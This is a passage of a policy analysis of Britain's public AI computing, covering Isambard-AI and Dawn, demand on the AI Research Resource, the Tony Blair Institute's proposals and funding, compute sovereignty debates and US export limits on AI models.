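| Dawn | 1,024 | 2,700 | 860 |
| Both | 6,472 | 20,000 | 6,300 |
| Share of 30,000 | 22% | 67% | 21% |

TBI's target could mean matching OpenAI's 2022 cluster or having the equivalent of 30,000 of the best chips on sale in 2023. The first two machines provided two-thirds of the computing power needed for the first and a fifth of that needed for the second. If the claim that Zenith has "six times" Dawn's computing power holds for 16-bit arithmetic, Zenith and Isambard-AI together equal nearly 34,000 A100s, and Britain reached the lower target in June 2026. By then the leading companies had moved far beyond that four-year-old standard.

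### Who uses it

Researchers, small companies and startups get free time on the AIRR. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which appeared in November 2026. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable". A companion report estimated that public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1.

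The figures on use are solid, but the evidence of benefits comes largely from users, who have an incentive to praise computing they get for free. The hardware also ages quickly. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

During the period that London Economics studied, the AIRR had enough capacity for its users. Since then the Sovereign AI Unit, now also called the Sovereign AI Fund, has brought in British AI companies as a new group of users. It offers them time on the AIRR and has up to £500 million to support them. The offer drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Sovereign AI doubled the startups' share in June 2026.

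Isambard-AI could not meet those requests even if it served only the startups. Its 5,448 GPUs, running for all 8,760 hours of a year, would supply 47.7 million GPU hours. The startups asked for 1.4 times that, and they compete for time with universities and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

Still, requests for free computing time are a poor measure of need. The average application was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 38 GPUs running for a year, which is reasonable for a young AI company. But applicants who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, and a few developers of large models may account for much of the total. Sovereign AI did not say how many hours it granted or over what period companies would use them. The figures are evidence that the AIRR has to reject or delay some work, but they do not measure how much of that work companies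 would pay for.

There is even more reason for caution about the government's forecast of total demand. Salmon reports that Technopolis, another consultancy, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The lower figure for today would require nearly 4 million H100s running continuously. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 2.6 gigawatts, more than the roughly 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that the roadmap implies Britain had in 2025. The estimate must therefore either include a lot of computing done abroad or be far too high.

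Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of advanced demand. But 15% of 33 billion hours is about 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply, so the estimate probably reflects answers to a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledged, over-represented users of national facilities.

### British chips and a new government

In June 2026 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. Its centrepiece is a £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR, separate from the £750 million project in Edinburgh. Much of this money was not new. DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, told MPs the same week that the department already had over £1 billion to expand the AIRR, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

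Mian said that the state would once have bought whichever chips seemed fastest, probably from one or two American companies. The new machine will instead combine several kinds of chip, so that British designers can win a first large customer. The plan reserved £400 million for specialised chips, including a £150 million advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy hardware before it is ready for sale.

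This serves a different purpose from TBI's 2023 proposal, which aimed to give researchers as much compute as possible, soon. Chips from young companies may be cheaper to run, or they may arrive late and lack the software researchers rely on. The supercomputer is due in 2030, which is also the deadline for the twentyfold increase, so any delay could make the government miss its target.

A new Labour government took office in the summer of 2026 and kept the programme. It moved DSIT's work on compute into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Before the October Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and new investment in chip design in Edinburgh.

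In early December ministers awarded the advance purchase contracts, worth £146.8 million, to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, three British companies whose hardware will go into the AIRR. The Sovereign AI Fund had already invested in Fractile and OLIX, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The state is therefore a shareholder in both companies and one of their first big customers, which helps them grow but gives officials a reason to overlook disappointing chips.

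### Did TBI influence these decisions?

TBI had access to the people who made these funding decisions. The best evidence is openDemocracy's report that senior TBI staff worked inside DSIT. Evidence that this access changed a decision is much harder to find.

The exascale computer was not TBI's idea. Parsons dates the first draft of the business case to August 2019, more than three years before Blair and Hague's first joint report. A government review in 2021 and the Future of Compute panel followed, and Hunt referred to the panel's review when he announced the money. Blair and Hague had urged ministers to accept the panel's recommendations, but ministers had little need of that encouragement because they had commissioned the panel themselves.

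TBI is more likely to have influenced the AIRR, whose budget tripled within months of TBI's call for a far larger cluster. TBI's June report may have helped persuade ministers that the first £100 million was too little. But the government also had other reasons to spend more, because it was about to host an international summit on AI safety and companies' spending on chips was rising fast. It bought a fifth of the accelerators that TBI wanted and did not rent an exascale machine within a year. The Labour government cancelled the next stage three months after TBI and Faculty had again recommended 30,000 chips.

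Government policy overlapped more with TBI's proposals after 2024. By 2026 startups shared the public machines, as TBI had wanted. The pledge of a twentyfold increase, about 109,000 H100s by the roadmap's measure, exceeds TBI's old target. But the pledge came from Clifford's report, and he and TBI could have reached similar conclusions by talking to the same founders and researchers. Drafts, minutes or an official's testimony could show whether TBI's papers changed a number or a date in the government's plans, but none has come to light.

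## Should Britain own its compute? The critics and TBI's revised position

In 2023 TBI wanted the state to acquire as many chips as OpenAI. By July 2025 it had given up part of the case for a large public cluster. *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published that month, argued that Britain "cannot and should not" join the race to train frontier models, because it lacks the money, land and electricity. The paper said Britain should concentrate on using AI, which would require many more data centres, and that private companies would pay for most of them.

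### Data centres for using AI

TBI estimated that Britain had about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 gigawatts, much of it poorly suited to AI. The United States had around 75% of the world's AI supercomputers, China about 15% and all other countries 10%. Because the 3% includes ordinary data centres, Britain's share of AI supercomputers may well have been lower, and the figure does not show that Britain had improved on its 1.3% share of scientific supercomputing in 2022.

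TBI gave four reasons for having substantial computing capacity in Britain. Some data, for example on health, finance or nuclear power, may be too sensitive to send abroad. Public services that rely on AI must keep running even if a friendly country runs short of compute and puts its own users first. Britain would struggle to influence international AI rules without a credible amount of compute. And if somebody builds artificial general intelligence, which TBI defined as AI at least as capable as a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, Britain would need computers to run it.

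The arguments about sensitive data and continuity are good, but they depend on who controls the computers as well as where they are. TBI's plan for privately funded data centres settles only the location. An American company that owns a data centre in Wales still has to obey American law. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, raised this problem when OpenAI offered to store British customers' data in Britain.

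The argument about influence is weaker. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, attributes Britain's standing to the AI Security Institute and adds that capital cannot buy it.

TBI then compared three strategies:

| Strategy | Capacity | Public money | TBI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout | Whatever companies choose to build | None beyond current plans | Leaves Britain dependent on other countries' compute |
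| Accelerated diversification | 3 to 5 gigawatts within a decade | "Minimal" | Preferred |
| Shoot for the moon | 15 to 30 gigawatts in five years | Part of a total above £40 billion | Unaffordable, and short of land and power |

TBI's preferred option is smaller than the government's target of 6 gigawatts of AI-ready capacity by 2030, and TBI did not explain the difference. It thought Britain was unlikely to reach 6 gigawatts at the current pace of construction, yet it also complained that the national grid operator was planning for too little demand. Its range was also wide. It wanted around ten new data centres of 300 megawatts to 1 gigawatt each, which would add 3 to 10 gigawatts to the existing 1.8.

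TBI calculated that 5 gigawatts by 2030 would keep Britain at about 3% of world capacity, and that without this capacity its share could fall below 1%. Meeting that target would require Britain to reach the top of the range in half the time TBI allowed. The warning about falling below 1% also looks exaggerated. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey expected the world to have between 122 and just over 150 gigawatts by 2030, and the 1.8 gigawatts Britain already had would be 1.2% to 1.5% of that. The share would fall below 1% only if much of the existing capacity were useless for AI.

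TBI was right to reject the largest option, which would have cost far more than £40 billion. TBI cited a forecast of a $1 trillion cluster drawing up to 100 gigawatts, which works out to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, even 15 gigawatts would cost $150 billion.

The preferred strategy relies on investors who have reasons to go elsewhere. TBI reported that British industrial electricity costs four times as much as American, and that electricity makes up 40% to 70% of a data centre's operating expenses. Projects totalling 771 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections, some for a decade. TBI wanted ministers to give data centres priority in the queue, let developers build beside existing gas plants, and order more nuclear power stations. Changes to the queue would cost the state little. Nuclear stations would take years to lower electricity bills and would need some public money, so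 "minimal" describes the public cost of the data centres better than that of the whole plan.

### Control, Steer, Depend

TBI moved further from ownership in January 2026. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts that countries need some domestic compute for essential services but says that people often overstate how much. The accompanying press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), names five authors: Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Keegan McBride, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander. Kakkad is neither among them nor among the nine contributors.

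They divided AI into seven layers: compute, energy, data, models, applications, talent and governance. In each layer, a government can take one of three positions:

- **Control** means ownership, legal authority or exclusive command over a system too important to outsource. The state need not own everything, but a foreign supplier must not be able to withdraw the system on its own. Japan's investment in its next national supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, is an example.
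- **Steer** means influencing a system that others own, through regulation, purchasing, partnerships or technical standards. This works only if the government has enough buying power or credibility.
- **Depend** means relying on foreign suppliers. A "maker" negotiates joint development or a transfer of technology, as India has tried to do in semiconductors. A "taker" adopts a finished system that it can barely inspect or change.

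A hospital service could combine all three. The NHS might control the patient records, steer the software company through its contract, and depend on an American model. Isambard-AI is mixed too, since the British state decides who uses it but depends on Nvidia for its chips.

The framework helps break up the vague question of whether a country is "sovereign". It does not specify how critical a service must be before the state should control it, or how much compute that would take. TBI told governments to work this out for themselves, and Britain is not one of its six case studies. Almost any policy fits the framework, including building the 30,000-chip cluster and renting all compute.

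In February 2023 Blair wanted the British government to control its own equivalents of ChatGPT. But in his foreword he called complete self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and usually impossible, and advised leaders to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre".

### The critics

Lord Sarfraz, a member of the House of Lords, had made a similar argument against TBI in 2024. In PoliticsHome's *Sovereign AI is a distraction*, he pointed out that even OpenAI has foreign investors and partners and had employed an Albanian-born, Canadian-educated chief technology officer. Advanced chips need materials and machines from around the world. If America's best-known AI company is not a purely national achievement, Britain would probably get worse technology at a higher price by attempting one. Sarfraz wanted Britain to work on data security and international safety agreements instead.

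He was right about self-sufficiency, but hardly anyone in the British debate was proposing it. A country that imports its chips can still want a computer that nobody abroad can switch off. The dependence is also unequal, because the US government can order OpenAI to stop serving foreigners, while OpenAI's British or French partners have no comparable power over the United States.

The Cambridge researchers had a more practical worry, that Britain could spend heavily on compute and stay just as dependent. It has no factories for advanced chips, and the government's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Nvidia are not binding. ai@cam contrasted the British state's £2 billion of AI investment with the more than €100 billion that France had announced in 2025. Public bodies were also buying AI from established foreign companies, which left British startups without a large first customer.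 The researchers feared "managed dependence" as a result. They wanted public buyers to consider whether a purchase builds British capabilities, and they wanted partnership agreements to require companies to transfer knowledge.

Dependence on foreign chips is still less dangerous than dependence on a foreign service. The same researchers observed that a foreign provider can disrupt an AI service remotely and instantly. A supercomputer in Bristol would keep working for years after chip deliveries stopped, which would give Britain time to respond, although spare parts and software support would run out. Ministers have since followed part of the Cambridge advice by promising to buy British chips, but those contracts do not change the software that hospitals and ministries use. Buying British also has a drawback if the British product is worse, because TBI considers failure to use the best systems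 a threat to sovereignty in itself.

In July 2026 Chatham House proposed a narrower target of enough capacity on British soil for "critical inference", with any surplus going to startups, universities and projects shared with other middle powers. This fits the risk better than a cluster designed for training, because people suffer the same day if a model that assigns ambulances stops working, while a researcher can usually wait a month for a training run.

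For the proposal to work, the government would need models that it can run without the developer's help, such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Startups using the surplus capacity would have to accept that the state might take it back in an emergency. Someone would also have to decide which services are critical and how much capacity they need, because Chatham House specified neither. TBI and Faculty estimated in 2024 that running AI across the whole public sector would cost £4.7 billion, so the critical part would probably cost much less.

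In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) focused more on who benefits within a country than on which country benefits. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Britain, Canada, the European Union, India and the United States. They found that most public computing schemes mainly serve researchers, and that subsidising AI without other reforms may strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. For instance, a startup might build its product on free public compute and then sell itself to one of those companies. Davies and Vipra wanted governments to explore conditions on free access and to require environmental commitments from suppliers and users.

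The conditions TBI proposed in 2023 were about safety, and would have required users who wanted more compute to accept more scrutiny. Conditions on ownership or public benefit would do more to keep the gains in Britain. But they would make free compute less attractive to the most ambitious startups, which need foreign investors, and an official would have to judge what counts as a public benefit.

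### The government's case for leverage

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, offered a different reason for public investment. She told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute. According to *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the UK government's summary of her speech, she wanted Britain to do a few things so well that other countries could not cut it out, rather than build everything alone. This meant backing British companies in areas of strength and setting standards with other middle powers. In June she repeated, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, that Britain should be a "keystone" in global technology.

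The same month, ministers applied the idea to chips in the *UK AI hardware plan*, which rules out copying whole supply chains and concentrates on areas such as chip design, photonics (computing or communicating with light) and chips that run models on small devices. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer also promised a sovereign compute strategy to support British startups.

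Leverage would give a foreign government a reason not to cut Britain off, which a supercomputer cannot do. But Britain has leverage only if customers abroad would find a British product hard to replace. The young chip companies that ministers are backing are far from that position, and a successful one might move abroad or be sold to a foreign buyer, as DeepMind was to Google in 2014. Leverage also works slowly, and although it may discourage a cut-off, it would not keep a hospital's software running after one.

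### TBI's funding

Davies and Vipra's first recommendation was to insulate public compute strategies from industry lobbying. TBI's critics think its funding makes this difficult. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025), in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle, had given or pledged TBI at least £257 million since 2021. TBI's turnover in 2023 was $145 million. Oracle had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

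Their investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymous. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like selling technology. Awo Ablo joined the boards of both organisations. TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate, that it does not advocate for any technology provider's commercial interests, and that choosing suppliers is a matter for governments. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist and a lead author of the 2023 AI report, said there was "no conflict of interest" and that donations were ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman did not suggest anyone had broken the law.

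The most direct link on compute is the steering committee for TBI's 2023 audit of national computing capacity. Bev Crair of Oracle was just one of the 13 members TBI thanked. Five others came from Omdia, the firm that did the audit, and one was Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute governance. TBI told governments in the publication that countries with the strongest relationships with large technology providers would be best placed to supply computing infrastructure. That conclusion suits any cloud company, although the providers discussed by name were mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

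Ellison's donations do not neatly explain TBI's positions. They began before TBI asked for a state cluster in 2023 and continued as it turned to private data centres and managed dependence. Oracle would gain more from the later policy, because a publicly owned cluster can replace rented cloud services. The timing of that change does not prove a motive, since many people without Oracle's money also changed their minds as costs rose. The investigation's evidence is stronger on health data, where a TBI paper found "good reasons" to build NHS records on an existing system that Oracle runs.

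Geoghegan and Bulman also found that Tom Westgarth, whose salary TBI paid, had worked inside the technology department on the small team behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This is the closest known connection between TBI and the plan's target of a twentyfold increase in sovereign compute, though there is no evidence that Westgarth proposed the target.

In September 2026, *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) described a membership scheme that offers companies networking at party conferences. TBI denied any impropriety. *Tony’s minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported that when Geoghegan asked about a source's claim that one company had paid £500,000, TBI accused him of a partisan agenda and said it would not engage further. None of this makes TBI's arithmetic wrong, but it is a good reason to check the figures independently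 and to ask who would win the contracts.

### Would an ally withhold access?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Foreign governments, companies and individuals lost access, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

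Washington lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that such limits shut out allies and AI safety institutes outside the United States.

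The sudden loss of access is now a realistic risk, especially since Britain had done nothing to provoke this one. But a larger AIRR would not have helped, because Anthropic held the models and British researchers could not have run them on any machine. The episode supports keeping open-weight models ready on computers that Britain controls, which is close to Chatham House's proposal.

The evidence on chips points the other way. When the Biden administration drew up limits on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, it exempted Britain and 17 other partners. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Cloud services are the least certain case. An interviewee told PoliticsHome it was "not clear" that American companies could defy their government if it ordered them to cut Britain off. A complete cut-off would also hurt American firms, so it is much less likely than temporary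 limits on the newest models.

### Do researchers need state-owned machines?

Researchers can also use public money to rent compute, as in India, which provides vouchers for commercial providers. Davies and Vipra judged that vouchers work well for small companies and can support scientific research, but may simply subsidise the largest cloud firms and cannot reduce a country's dependence on them. They thought state-run AI machines were better for safety research and for sovereignty.

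By a rough calculation, Britain's public AI supercomputers cost about as much per chip as the cheapest commercial rentals if they are always busy. The government set aside £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn, which together have 6,472 accelerators. If these run without a break for five years, each chip costs about £1.06 an hour, or £1.60 if electricity and staff add half as much again. In 2025 companies typically rented out H100s for $2 to $4 an hour, or about £1.50 to £3. At half use, the public machines would cost more than £3 an hour, which is above the typical rental range.

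Demand for the AIRR suggests that its machines will stay busy, so owning them is reasonable value for a steady base of research. Ownership also lets the AI Security Institute run sensitive tests without a commercial host. Renting is better for short peaks in demand, because an owned chip costs almost as much when idle as when in use, though machines suited to scientific simulation are harder to rent.

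### Would the money do more elsewhere?

TBI's 2023 audit ended by warning that a supercomputer may bring a country short-term prestige, but that a stable power supply will bring greater returns in the long run. This is in tension with TBI's call for a British cluster, but the warning was meant for countries with frequent power cuts, which Britain does not have. Britain's problems are the price of electricity and the wait for a grid connection. Reforming the connection queue takes legislation and officials' time more than money, so ministers do not have to choose between that and a supercomputer.

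Spending on skills and adoption competes more directly for the budget. TBI cited estimates that AI could save the British public sector £10 billion a year by the end of this parliament, but also found that many firms had yet to adopt AI even in its older forms. Chatham House argued that Britain's gains will depend on whether factories, laboratories and the grid can turn cheap AI into output. The Cambridge researchers cited Tract, a British AI company that closed after two years because, its founders said, the home market was too small and resistant to change, a problem more GPUs would not have solved.

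The estimate of £6 in benefits for each £1 of public AI compute doesn't settle whether the money would be better spent on training staff or redesigning services, because nobody has produced a comparable figure for those. The savings TBI cited are only potential, and achieving them would also take compute, though mostly for inference, which departments can rent. This missing evidence matters more as the funding requests grow. In September 2026 technology executives asked the government for over £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026). That is about 20 times what ministers had committed to expanding the AIRR.
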